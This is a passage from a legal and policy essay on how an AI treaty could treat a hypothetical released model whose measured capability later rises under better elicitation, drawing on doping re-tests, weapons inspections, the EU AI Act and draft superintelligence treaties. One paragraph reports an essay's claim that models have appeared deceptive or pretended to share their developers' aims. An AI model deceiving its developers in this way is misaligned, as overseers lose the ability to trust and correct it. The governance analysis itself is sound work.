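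Experts can test open-weight M repeatedly, as they could the missile, but the State cannot take it back, just as it could not take back the explosion. Any remedy depends on whether there was a breach at release, so the date matters most for models that are hardest to withdraw.

The Iraqi procedure would be hard to copy because Iraq was subject to binding Security Council decisions after losing a war, and inspectors could enter its factories without notice. M's home State would have joined its agreement voluntarily, and no outside body could order it to withdraw M unless the agreement created that power. Iraq declared the long flights itself and lost an entire missile programme as a result. A company that expects similar treatment has a reason to test less or withhold its best scores, which is another argument for a tolerance clause that protects only those who report.

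Removing the object can also remove the evidence. In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed its stocks of VX, a nerve agent, and the records, and inspectors could never establish how much it had made. In 1998 they took samples from fragments of missile warheads that they had first examined in 1992. One national laboratory found breakdown products of VX, but Iraq disputed the result. Three laboratories then tested further fragments, and only one found a possible trace of a nerve agent, not necessarily VX.

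UNMOVIC afterwards required at least two outside laboratories to analyse each sample, and set aside one portion for Iraq and another for its own reference store. Similar rules would suit M. Two independent teams would repeat the March 2029 test, and a neutral body would hold a sealed copy of the original weights. UNMOVIC also concluded that samples should be kept long enough for scientists to develop more sensitive methods, because the first samples from a biological weapons plant had tested negative.

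## Olympic samples tested again with new methods

UN inspectors in Iraq eventually recommended keeping old samples until scientists had better tests. The International Olympic Committee (IOC) has done this since the 2004 Athens Games, freezing athletes' urine and blood after the first analysis so that laboratories can test them again years later. An athlete can therefore lose a medal because a new method reveals a substance that was already banned when the athlete competed. This is the closest working parallel to Model M's case, which also involves an old rule, an old fact and a new way of detecting that fact.

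Retesting stored samples makes sense because anti-doping rules forbid the presence of a banned substance in an athlete's sample, whether or not a laboratory can detect it at the time. The rules are similar to a latent-capability limit. If they were like a fixed-test limit and forbade only a positive result in the test used at the Games, the IOC would have had no reason to keep the samples.

### The London 2012 programme

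The body breaks a steroid down into substances called metabolites, which laboratories look for in urine. Before 2012, tests for the steroid turinabol relied on metabolites that are detectable for only a few days. That year, Timofei Sobolevsky and Grigory Rodchenkov described a test for other metabolites, which remain detectable for 50 days or more. An athlete who stopped taking turinabol a month before the Games would probably have passed the old test, but the same urine could fail the new one.

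The International Testing Agency reports in *Re-analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* that the programme covered 2,727 samples and found 73 violations, mostly for steroids that the long-term metabolite test detected. The IOC withdrew 31 medals and reallocated 46. The second number is larger because removing one gold medallist can move three other athletes up. The laboratories used the latest methods but looked for substances that the rules prohibited in 2012.

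The violations amount to 2.7% of the samples, but this percentage is not an estimate of how many competitors doped, because the agency chose samples partly by risk, and weightlifting and athletics account for 64 of the 73 cases. A second negative result also doesn't prove that an athlete was clean, since even the newer test misses someone who stopped doping early enough. Both a negative retest and a failed attempt to raise an AI model's score show only what the method used could find.

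### Anna Chicherova's bronze medal

Anna Chicherova, a Russian high jumper, came third in Beijing and gave a urine sample on 24 August 2008. The Beijing laboratory found no banned substance in it. In 2016, after investigations into organised doping in Russia, the IOC had just under 1,000 Beijing samples and more than 400 London samples tested again. More than 100 contained a banned substance, and over three-quarters of the findings were turinabol. Chicherova's Beijing sample was one of the positives. Her London sample, from a competition she had won, tested negative again.

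The IOC disqualified Anna Chicherova from the Beijing event and demanded her medal back. The Court of Arbitration for Sport rejected her appeal in *Arbitration CAS 2016/A/4839 Anna Chicherova v. International Olympic Committee (IOC)* (2017).

Her main complaint about timing was that she had accepted the rules of 2008, while the laboratory had followed technical standards issued in 2015 and 2016. Hans Michael Riemer, a Swiss law professor who gave evidence for her, thought it highly unusual for a contract to let one side change the testing procedure later. The panel replied that the 2008 anti-doping rules governed athletes' conduct and still applied, while the technical standards governed the work of laboratories, which "should be able to benefit from any advancement in techniques". This is close to the distinction between new law and new evidence that the Island of Palmas award illustrates.

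The distinction was less clear in practice, because the newer standards also reduced an athlete's procedural rights, which had nothing to do with better chemistry. Each athlete's urine goes into two bottles, A and B. The laboratory had not resealed Chicherova's A bottle after the first analysis, so the IOC relied on the B bottle, which the laboratory split into two parts. The 2008 standard required that the athlete have an opportunity to attend the splitting, but the newer one required only an independent witness.

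The panel answered that her right to attend applied to the second, confirming analysis, and that in any case she had sent a scientist to watch the splitting. The IOC had also offered her several dates. That answer is fair on these facts, but a State might not get the same opportunities. A treaty that lets test methods improve should separately guarantee the State's right to attend a re-test and have its own expert repeat it.

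Chicherova also argued that the negative result of 2008 was a decision in her favour, which the IOC could have challenged only within 21 days. The panel held that it was only a report of an analysis and its result, not a decision. The IOC had pointed out that such a report is normally correct when the laboratory issues it, because the sample did not test positive by the methods used. Similarly, the company's report that M scored 38% remains true after March 2029.

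A licence is different because the ministry makes a decision by granting it. If the licence certifies that M complies with the treaty, the company may argue that the question is settled. It would be safer for the ministry to record in the licence the score and the methods used to produce it, and to reserve the right to reopen the question.

Chicherova also objected to the delay. The new turinabol test had existed since about 2012, and she saw no reason for the IOC to wait until 2016. The panel accepted the IOC's policy of re-testing near the end of the eight years that the rules allowed. Tests cost money, each bottle holds a limited amount of urine, and waiting gives scientists more time to improve their methods. The panel added a caveat for substances that can form or break down in storage, but turinabol does not form naturally. Chicherova's lawyer received formal notice of the positive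 result about ten weeks before the eight years ran out.

She also said that the signature on her Beijing entry form was not hers. The panel agreed that it looked different from her other signatures, but held that she had accepted the rules by competing and giving a sample. She had admitted knowing in 2008 that the IOC could re-test her sample for eight years. That admission weakens any complaint that the re-test was a surprise, and it is a good reason to give developers the same notice of re-testing before they release a model.

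### Disqualification without fault

Disqualification is automatic, which is the harshest part of the system. Chicherova argued that after eight years she had no real chance of proving her innocence. The panel conceded that the rule can be harsh but considered fault irrelevant to the result of one event. It asked only whether she had competed with the benefit of a banned substance. If she had, the record should show who jumped highest without one. A different body would decide whether to ban her from future competitions, and she could still defend herself there.

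This reasoning is persuasive as long as the corrected record is more accurate than the old one. In this event the fourth and fifth athletes had also lost their places for doping, so the bronze medal would pass to the sixth, whom nobody had tested in Beijing. The panel thought it unreasonable to expect tests of every finalist. That may be right, but it means re-testing can catch only athletes whose samples exist. If an AI treaty required only some companies to preserve their models, it could penalise those companies while a company that kept nothing escaped a penalty for a worse model.

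### A test validated after the Games

Davide Rebellin, an Italian cyclist, gave blood on 5 August 2008 and won silver in the Beijing road race four days later. The Beijing laboratory tested his blood for growth hormone and found none. In 2009 the IOC ordered new tests for CERA, a recent version of the hormone EPO, which increases red blood cell production. A laboratory in Lausanne detected CERA, and a French laboratory confirmed this in both of his samples.

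The French laboratory's method separates types of EPO by their electric charge. The IOC had approved it for urine in 2000, but the laboratory completed its internal validation for blood only on 25 September 2008, a month after the Games ended. Formal accreditation followed in July 2009, after the tests on Rebellin's blood. Rebellin argued that the method was therefore not valid when the laboratory used it on him.

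In July 2010, the Court of Arbitration for Sport upheld Davide Rebellin's disqualification in *TAS 2009/A/2018 Davide Rebellin c. CIO*. Laboratory standards allowed an accredited laboratory to extend an existing method once it had validated the extension internally. The laboratory had to do this before analysing the sample, but not necessarily before the athlete gave it. The later accreditation only confirmed that the method had been sound.

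Rebellin's expert, the haematologist Giovanni Inghilleri, accepted the method in principle but thought it had to be used in many more cases before its reliability on blood was proven. Laboratories had used it in about 20 cases by the time of the hearing. Françoise Lasne, one of the main witnesses for the method, had helped to develop it. Inghilleri's caution was reasonable, but the panel had better evidence than Lasne's testimony, because the Lausanne laboratory had used a different method and the two methods together used three different antibodies.

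A tribunal could treat the March 2029 method the same way. The method need not have existed in June 2028, but someone should validate it before using it to accuse a State, preferably by getting a similar result from M with a second method. Rebellin's first test differs from Chicherova's because nobody in Beijing had looked for CERA in his blood, so the negative result was no evidence about whether he had used it. If M's company had tested only for biological knowledge, its report would likewise be no evidence about hacking.

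### How the World Anti-Doping Code divides old and new rules

The panels in both cases worked out the timing largely from the rules of 2008. The World Anti-Doping Agency's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, deals with it expressly:

| Question | Which rules apply |
|---|---|
| Did the athlete break a rule, and what is the sanction? | Those in force at the time of the violation |
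| Is the newer rule milder? | The panel may apply the newer rule if it finds that appropriate |
| How should the case proceed? | The 2027 procedural rules |
| How long may organisations wait before starting a case? | Ten years, including for older violations, unless the earlier period had already expired |
| Does a newly banned substance count in older cases? | No, unless the change to the list specifically provides for it |

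Lawyers call the principle in the second row *lex mitior*, the milder law. States have no such protection unless their treaty provides it.

The World Anti-Doping Agency classifies the time limit as procedural, so a longer period can apply to old violations unless the original period has already expired. This classification is defensible because the limit governs how long an organisation has to bring a case, not what an athlete may do. The exception for expired periods protects people who had good reason to believe they were safe. But practice has varied. The International Testing Agency treats the earlier extension from eight years to ten as covering only samples collected in or after 2015, and it closed the London programme in 2020. Under wording like that of the 2027 Code, the programme might have continued until 2022.

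For M, the 50% limit would be substantive, and the rules on storing weights and arranging re-tests would be procedural. The test method would usually be procedural too, but under a fixed-test limit it would be substantive, even if the treaty put it in a technical annex.

### Meldonium

Meldonium, a heart drug made in Latvia, raised the opposite problem, because athletes could test positive under a new rule for use that was lawful at the time. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) banned the drug from 1 January 2016. More than 100 athletes tested positive in the following months, and some said they had stopped taking it in 2015.

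Strictly speaking, charging the athletes did not apply the ban retroactively, because the rules forbid the presence of a banned substance in a sample, and the drug was present after the ban began. But an athlete who took the last tablet in December had done nothing wrong. The athlete could not make the drug leave the body any faster, and nobody knew exactly how long that took.

In April 2016 WADA issued guidance on athletes who tested positive for meldonium, which had been banned from 1 January. If an athlete had taken the drug before that date and could not reasonably have known that it would still be present, a panel could find no fault. A concentration below one microgram per millilitre in a sample from before 1 March would support that finding. WADA revised its figures in June after further research. The guidance did not help athletes who kept taking the drug after the ban began. The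 tennis player Maria Sharapova, who admitted doing so, was suspended for two years, which the Court of Arbitration for Sport reduced to 15 months.

The variant of M's case in which the limit is lowered is similar. If the 35% limit also covers models that remain available, the agreement could give the State 60 days to end the service and rule out any penalty for the period before that.

WADA used the concentration of meldonium to estimate when an athlete had taken it. For an open-weight M, a download site's records could show whether someone published a copy before or after the limit changed. But unlike meldonium, which eventually leaves the body, downloaded copies of M do not disappear with time, so a grace period cannot solve the problem of old copies.

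### Preserved weights and a right to re-test

A re-testing system for AI models could copy most of the Olympic design:

| Olympic practice | Equivalent for M |
|---|---|
| Store sealed samples | A neutral body stores the weights from the day of release |
| Announce re-testing in the rules of the Games | The treaty and the company's licence announce it before release |
| Allow ten years | Allow a fixed period, which may differ for open weights |
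| Remove the result without proof of fault | The State ends the service once a second team confirms the score |
| Decide on a ban separately, according to fault | A tribunal decides separately whether the State took proper care |

A model's weights are easier to authenticate than a urine sample. Chicherova suggested that someone might have swapped her sample, but she never asked for the DNA test that could have shown whose it was. M's weights can be used to calculate a digital fingerprint, which would almost certainly change if even one parameter changed. If the State deposited that fingerprint with the other parties on 1 June 2028, anyone could later check whether the researchers tested the same model in March 2029.

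Besides the weights, the neutral body should keep the software needed to run M, the agreed tasks, the scoring program and the company's test logs, since METR could not easily re-test some older models on its new tasks. A second copy of a valuable model is a target for thieves. The neutral body could reduce that risk by letting testers run M on its own computers without taking the weights.

The IOC's reasons for waiting mostly do not apply to M. Testing does not use up the weights, so researchers can examine M as often as they can pay for computing time. Delay is also riskier than in sport, because an over-limit model may do harm while it is in service, whereas a race from 2008 is over. Chicherova complained that the IOC should have acted sooner, and a similar complaint would be stronger against M's regulators if they left an affordable new method unused for four years. A treaty could require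 a re-test every year, and whenever a published method produces a large gain on similar models.

Without a clause on time limits, a claim over M would have no fixed expiry date. In 1992, in Nauru's case against Australia over phosphate mining, the International Court of Justice held that international law sets no specific limit, although a long delay may make a claim inadmissible. A fixed period would give companies and States more certainty and limit storage costs. Ten years seems long for a hosted model that customers abandon after two. For a ban on availability, the period could end three years after the service does. Open weights may justify the full ten years, because copies can remain in use without the company doing anything more.

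Withdrawing M only partly matches disqualification, because it affects only the future, while disqualification also takes back what the athlete gained. The closer equivalent of a medal is the money the company earned from M, perhaps while a rival held back a model that had scored 55% in more thorough tests. The parties could require the company to give up some of that profit even if it was not at fault. This would be harsh on a company that had tested properly, but it would stop companies from profiting from weak testing.

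### Reopening a judgment

Chicherova's case was easy to reopen because no tribunal had cleared her in 2008. A court judgment is much harder to reopen. Under Article 61 of its Statute, the International Court of Justice may revise a judgment only if someone discovers a decisive fact that neither the Court nor the party asking for revision knew when the Court gave the judgment. The party's ignorance must not be due to negligence, and the party must apply within six months of the discovery and within ten years of the judgment.

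The Court has applied these conditions strictly. In 1985 it refused to revise a judgment on the seabed boundary between Tunisia and Libya. Tunisia relied on the exact limits of a Libyan oil concession, but the Court found that Tunisia could have obtained them earlier with normal diligence. In 2003 the Court refused a request from Yugoslavia, which argued that its admission to the United Nations in 2000 showed that it had not been a member when the Court ruled against it in 1996. The Court held that a party cannot base a revision on an event after the judgment.

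Suppose another State had sued over M in 2028, and a tribunal with the same rule had dismissed the claim that December because nobody could get more than 38%. Under a latent-capability limit, the claimant could ask for revision after the March 2029 result. The new method, like Yugoslavia's admission, came after the judgment, so the claimant should rely on M's ability, which existed but was unknown in December 2028. The claimant would have to apply by 1 September 2029. If it had access to M, and a larger token budget would have shown the same ability in 2028, the application could fail for the same reason as Tunisia's.

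Under a reasonable-effort limit that applies at release, the result would be decisive only if it showed that competent testers could have gone above 50% in June 2028.

### Where the comparison fails

The Court of Arbitration for Sport treated Chicherova's case as one of contract and private law. She had accepted the anti-doping rules herself, and the finding concerned a substance in her own body. M's home State accepts the treaty by ratifying it, but a company builds and tests M. The company would have to accept re-testing separately, for instance through its licence. An international tribunal would also not have to follow a sports court's awards.

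Athletes also usually know what they have taken. The IOC remarked that turinabol "does not come in coffee, nor in legitimate supplements". The prospect of a better test in eight years may therefore deter an athlete from using turinabol. M's company, however, may sincerely believe that 38% is the best M can do. If so, the prospect of re-testing can only encourage the company to test M more thoroughly or leave a larger margin below the limit.

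The most important difference is in the measurement. Turinabol does not occur naturally, so under the rule it is either present or absent. Christiane Ayotte, head of the Montreal anti-doping laboratory, told the panel that a false positive was impossible. M's score is less clear-cut because it depends on the tasks, as GPT-5's did, and because the new method might have supplied part of the ability.

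Anti-doping laboratories guard against contamination with negative controls, which are samples known not to contain the substance. Researchers could similarly apply the March 2029 method to a much weaker model. If that model also scored above 50%, its score would probably reflect the method rather than the model's own ability, and the 61% would be poor evidence of what M could do at release.

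## What AI drafts and laws do about models already released

Anti-doping officials could re-test Chicherova's urine because the 2008 rules already allowed it. The main drafts for AI agreements, by contrast, mostly regulate training, which ends before a model is released, so they barely address Model M's problem.

### Limits on training

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a 2025 book arguing that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, would lead to human extinction. Its website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The drafters say they are not well versed in international law, so gaps in the wording may be oversights.

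Article IV of the draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations and any post-training run (further training of an existing model) above 10²³. States must report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations in advance to a new international agency.

Only one clause, in Article II, mentions models from before the treaty. It classes any training of such a model as post-training, so each run may use only a tenth of the operations allowed for a new model. Read literally, the clause would permit twenty runs of 9 × 10²² operations each, though the agency would know about every run beforehand and could pause it. No clause requires anyone to withdraw an old model, however many operations were used to train it.

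Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) deliberately make the same choice in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They would ban new training above 10²⁴ operations but keep current models in use. They put the training of two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, at about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations. Nobody could recall either model now, so exempting them gives up little. But the exemption assumes that current models are safe to run. Scher and colleagues accept that if a model could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments would also have to control its use, which would be more invasive.

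The annotations to the draft mention a precedent for dealing with existing objects, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which named the ships that its five parties had to scrap. An AI treaty could similarly list hosted models in an annex, so that each State would know before signing which of its companies' products it was giving up.

Article IV also requires a State that discovers a training run above the limit to report it, and to halt it if it is still going on. If the run has finished, reporting is the only specific duty. The draft doesn't treat a prompt report as an excuse, unlike the American-Soviet understanding on slight, unintended breaches. It also doesn't specify what happens to the resulting model, although the agency's council may impose "restrictions on AI activities", which could include taking the model offline.

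The draft's only limit on capability itself is in Article I, which forbids States to develop or deploy superintelligence, defined as an AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The word "could" makes this a limit on latent capability, and because it applies to deployment, it would cover a model that predates the treaty.

### What a compute limit misses

Suppose M's training took 8 × 10²³ operations. A better way of using M does not change that figure, so M complies with the draft in both June 2028 and March 2029.

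Someone could still discover a violation late, for instance if the company had hidden part of the training run. Scholefield and colleagues also report disagreement over whether a compute threshold should include post-training and the computing power used to run a model. But these disputes are about records and definitions, so a new elicitation method cannot reopen them.

The cost of this stability is that the treaty takes no notice of M's jump from 38% to 61%. The limit also weakens with time. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After n years, a run at the legal limit would then be worth

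10²⁴ × 3ⁿ

operations at the efficiency of the starting year. That passes DeepSeek-R1's 4 × 10²⁴ after about 15 months and reaches 9 × 10²⁴ after two years. Progress can also come in jumps. One estimate they cite is that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

Both proposals therefore restrict research into better training methods. But the draft treaty's definition of those methods excludes anything that doesn't change a model's parameters, such as prompting. The researchers who got 61% from M would apparently have been free to look for their method and publish it. This exclusion is probably right, since regulators depend on such research, but it means the abilities of existing models could keep growing under the treaty.

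Article XIII of the draft partly closes this gap. The agency may require tests of models, update its test methods, and use the results to help decide whether to revise the thresholds. If M scored 61%, the agency could cut the limit for future training runs to 5 × 10²³ operations, but M would stay in service. The article also covers only models that come from declared training within the limits, so a model that predates the treaty would escape testing unless its owner trained it further.

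### Thresholds that move

The agency's director-general may change the compute limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the agency's 15-member council approves it, by majority vote if necessary. A new limit can therefore bind a State that voted against it or had no vote, whereas amendments to the main text need every party's acceptance.

The draft does not specify what happens to a training run that is under way when the limit is lowered. Suppose a company begins a run of 8 × 10²³ operations with the agency's approval, and has performed 6 × 10²³ of them by 10 March, when the director-general cuts the limit to 5 × 10²³. Under the ordinary intertemporal rules, the earlier operations were lawful, but the State must stop the run from 10 March. If the council lets the change lapse on 9 April, the run may resume. A State that let the run continue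 during those 30 days would still be responsible for the breach, because a later change in the law does not erase it.

Other proposals revise their thresholds too. Scholefield and colleagues describe one that would have the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit, and other researchers want a review every couple of months. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues propose themselves, would let a network of government AI safety institutes pause development if audits showed unacceptable risk. That power would not help much with M, which the company finished developing before June 2028.

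The campaign group PauseAI includes in its threshold any model whose capabilities "are expected to exceed GPT-4". This wording handles time quite well because it depends on what people expected of M when it was released in June 2028. Discovering nine months later that M is more capable than expected cannot turn the release into a breach. However, developers could benefit from low expectations, and PauseAI concedes that capabilities are hard to predict.

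Limits may also go up. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* examines when parties should relax a compute limit, and finds that none of the comparable treaties it surveyed sets specific criteria for its own termination. It recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would specify the conditions for safe development. If those conditions relied on test scores, the organisation would face M's problem on a larger scale, because a better test method might show a year later that the models were more capable than they had looked. The parties should therefore keep the power to lower the limit again quickly.

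A threshold can also be based on harm. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimate a model's extra annual harm from the number of attacks, their chance of success and the damage each one does. They multiply this by a factor for the type of release, which is 1 for public access through the developer's servers and can be higher for open weights. If M would cause $0.8 billion of extra harm a year as a hosted model and the factor for open weights were 1.5, publishing the weights would raise the figure to $1.2 billion. A limit of $1 billion would then permit the hosted service but not the open release.

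The drawback is that many things can change the answer. Anterola and colleagues start from global cybercrime losses of about $500 billion a year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion) and describe their other inputs as illustrative. For biological risks, they found too little evidence to set a number. They intend the estimates to change as data and tests improve, so such a figure is a good reason to review a model but a poor basis for accusing a State. A new crime survey could put M over the limit even if nobody had learned anything new about M.

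### A change of status under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for general-purpose models that took effect on 2 August 2025. Companies with models already on the EU market by that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned the dates for high-risk systems, a separate category.

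An old model is thus neither permanently exempt nor unlawful on the first day. A treaty that banned making over-limit models available could treat the early-release variant the same way by allowing two years to test M and, if necessary, withdraw it.

The Act imposes heavier duties on companies whose models carry "systemic risk". It presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold the Commission can change. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It may consider factors such as benchmark results and the number of users. The company must evaluate any model in this group by state-of-the-art methods, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

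Suppose the Commission designates M in June 2029 because of the 61% result. The new duties begin with the designation, which does not imply that the company broke any rule in June 2028. M could have gained the same status just by becoming popular. The company may ask the Commission to reconsider after six months.

One provision could still apply from the date of release. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks once its model has "high-impact capabilities", which means capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. If M had them in June 2028 but nobody found them until March 2029, a notice given then would probably not be late. The Act refers to capabilities evaluated with appropriate tools, so an ability that no evaluator has found should not start the two-week period. M may also never meet the test, because the most advanced models may be far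 ahead of it by March 2029.

The Act exempts providers of open-source models from certain paperwork, but not if the model poses a systemic risk, so designation would end those exemptions for an open-weight M. The Commission can also demand that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

### Punishing people

A State that breaches a treaty usually pays compensation or apologises, but a developer's staff could go to prison. The draft treaty requires each State to penalise banned research. Its annotations suggest that the parties consider extending the definition of crimes against humanity to cover researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence.

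International law is much stricter about retroactive rules when they impose criminal punishment. Under Article 15 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a court may not convict anyone for an act that was not a crime under national or international law when the person committed it, or impose a heavier penalty than the one that applied then. If a later law provides a lighter penalty, the offender benefits, though the United States opted out of that rule when it joined the Covenant in 1992.

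Treaty parties can agree to displace the presumption against retroactivity in Article 28 of the Vienna Convention. No legislature can lawfully displace Article 15 of the Covenant, and governments may not suspend it even in a national emergency. The difference makes sense because a State negotiates its obligations and can refuse to sign, while an individual cannot opt out of the law and needs to know in advance what it forbids. The Covenant makes an exception for acts that were already criminal under general principles of law recognised by the community of nations. War crimes are the usual example, and releasing an over-limit AI model falls far outside that category.

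In the early-release variant, M's home State could therefore agree to bear responsibility for a 2027 release, but it could not jail the company's staff for that release under a 2028 law.

A bill in the US Congress shows that a law's effect on models already released depends on exactly what it forbids. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and it has not become law. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would ban building or deploying superintelligence and pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (Reason, 2026), a critical article, reports that the bill would also forbid anyone to possess a system with any of six "precursor"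 traits, including "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

Possession is a continuing act, so someone who built a system with a listed trait before the law took effect could commit an offence by keeping it, though not by having built it. Reason points out that, by the sponsors' account, today's models can "automate research to build smarter AI". If so, the leading companies would possess banned systems on the day the law took effect. So might anyone who still had a copy of an open-weight model of that kind. A law like this needs a grace period, as the meldonium ban did, because athletes who had taken the drug before it was banned could still have traces of it afterwards.

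Suppose that a similar law was in force when the company released M, and that the 61% result shows M has a trait the law forbids. Article 15 would not prevent a prosecution merely because the evidence is new. Police can use DNA to solve a burglary committed before DNA testing was invented. But unlike the burglar, who knew about the burglary, nobody at M's company knew what M could do.

Whether M was forbidden at release might depend on the bill's wording. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence partly as a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" human-level capabilities. To exhibit something normally means to show it, and American courts tend to resolve serious doubt about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. On that reading, M exhibited nothing forbidden until March 2029. The word "easily"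 works rather like a reasonable-effort limit. But the word "capacity" in the list of precursor traits suggests a latent-capability limit, under which M had the trait at release.

Even then, a requirement of recklessness would protect most developers, because in American law recklessness usually means knowing of a substantial risk and disregarding it. As with due diligence, knowing in general that tests can understate a model's abilities should not be enough. A prosecutor should have to show something more specific, such as that managers hid a result of 55%. An executive who keeps M running after reading about the 61% result is in a much worse position.

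A law that punished developers who were not at fault would be harder to justify. In *Sud Fondi v. Italy* (2009), builders had obtained permits for a group of buildings on the coast at Bari, but the Italian courts later found that the law did not allow building there. The courts acquitted the builders, whose mistake had been unavoidable, but confiscated the land and buildings anyway. The European Court of Human Rights held that the confiscation violated the European Convention's ban on retroactive punishment, reasoning that punishment presupposes some personal fault. The Court does allow States to create some offences that require no proof of intent or negligence. The builders had also misunderstood an obscure law, while M's developers would have been mistaken about a fact. But if the company ran every test known in June 2028, its staff seem at least as blameless as the builders.

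### Commitments that nobody made

A short online essay, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, proposes that AI companies act as if they had made if-then commitments a few years ago. In such a commitment, a developer promises that if a model has a certain ability, it will halt development or deployment until certain safeguards are in place. The essay argues that someone writing in 2020 might have called for a pause if an AI seemed deceptive or pretended to share its developers' aims, and that models have since done this or come close to it. Because nobody knows which safeguards are appropriate, it argues, companies should pause until safety researchers agree on them and developers have put them in place.

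The argument has some force. People get used to each new ability as it arrives, and companies can rewrite their own thresholds, so asking what people would have promised in 2020 can show how far the standard has slipped. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy once listed cyberattacks as a serious risk whose threshold was not yet clear, and the February 2026 version dropped the category.

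As a legal rule, the imagined promise would fail for lack of consent. A State is bound by the treaty it ratified, and a tribunal could not hold M's home State to a stricter limit on the ground that sensible governments would have agreed to one in 2020. The promise also has no text. Different people would have listed different warning signs, and anyone writing a list now will tend to remember the signs that have since appeared and forget the others.

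A company also cannot plan around a commitment that somebody else will imagine later. The essay concedes that at least one of its milestones was not strictly met, and replies that developers should pause when a system looks potentially dangerous, even if the danger is not certain. That is a reasonable attitude to safety, but a treaty limit of 50% would mean little if 48% also counted as a breach.

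These objections are weaker than they would be against real retroactive liability, because the essay's proposal is only for a pause from now on, without punishment for earlier releases. A company or government could adopt the idea voluntarily, and could also replace the imagined list with a real one by asking a panel of experts each year to write down which results would alarm them. A State deciding what to do about M in March 2029 could then look up what experts had feared in 2027.
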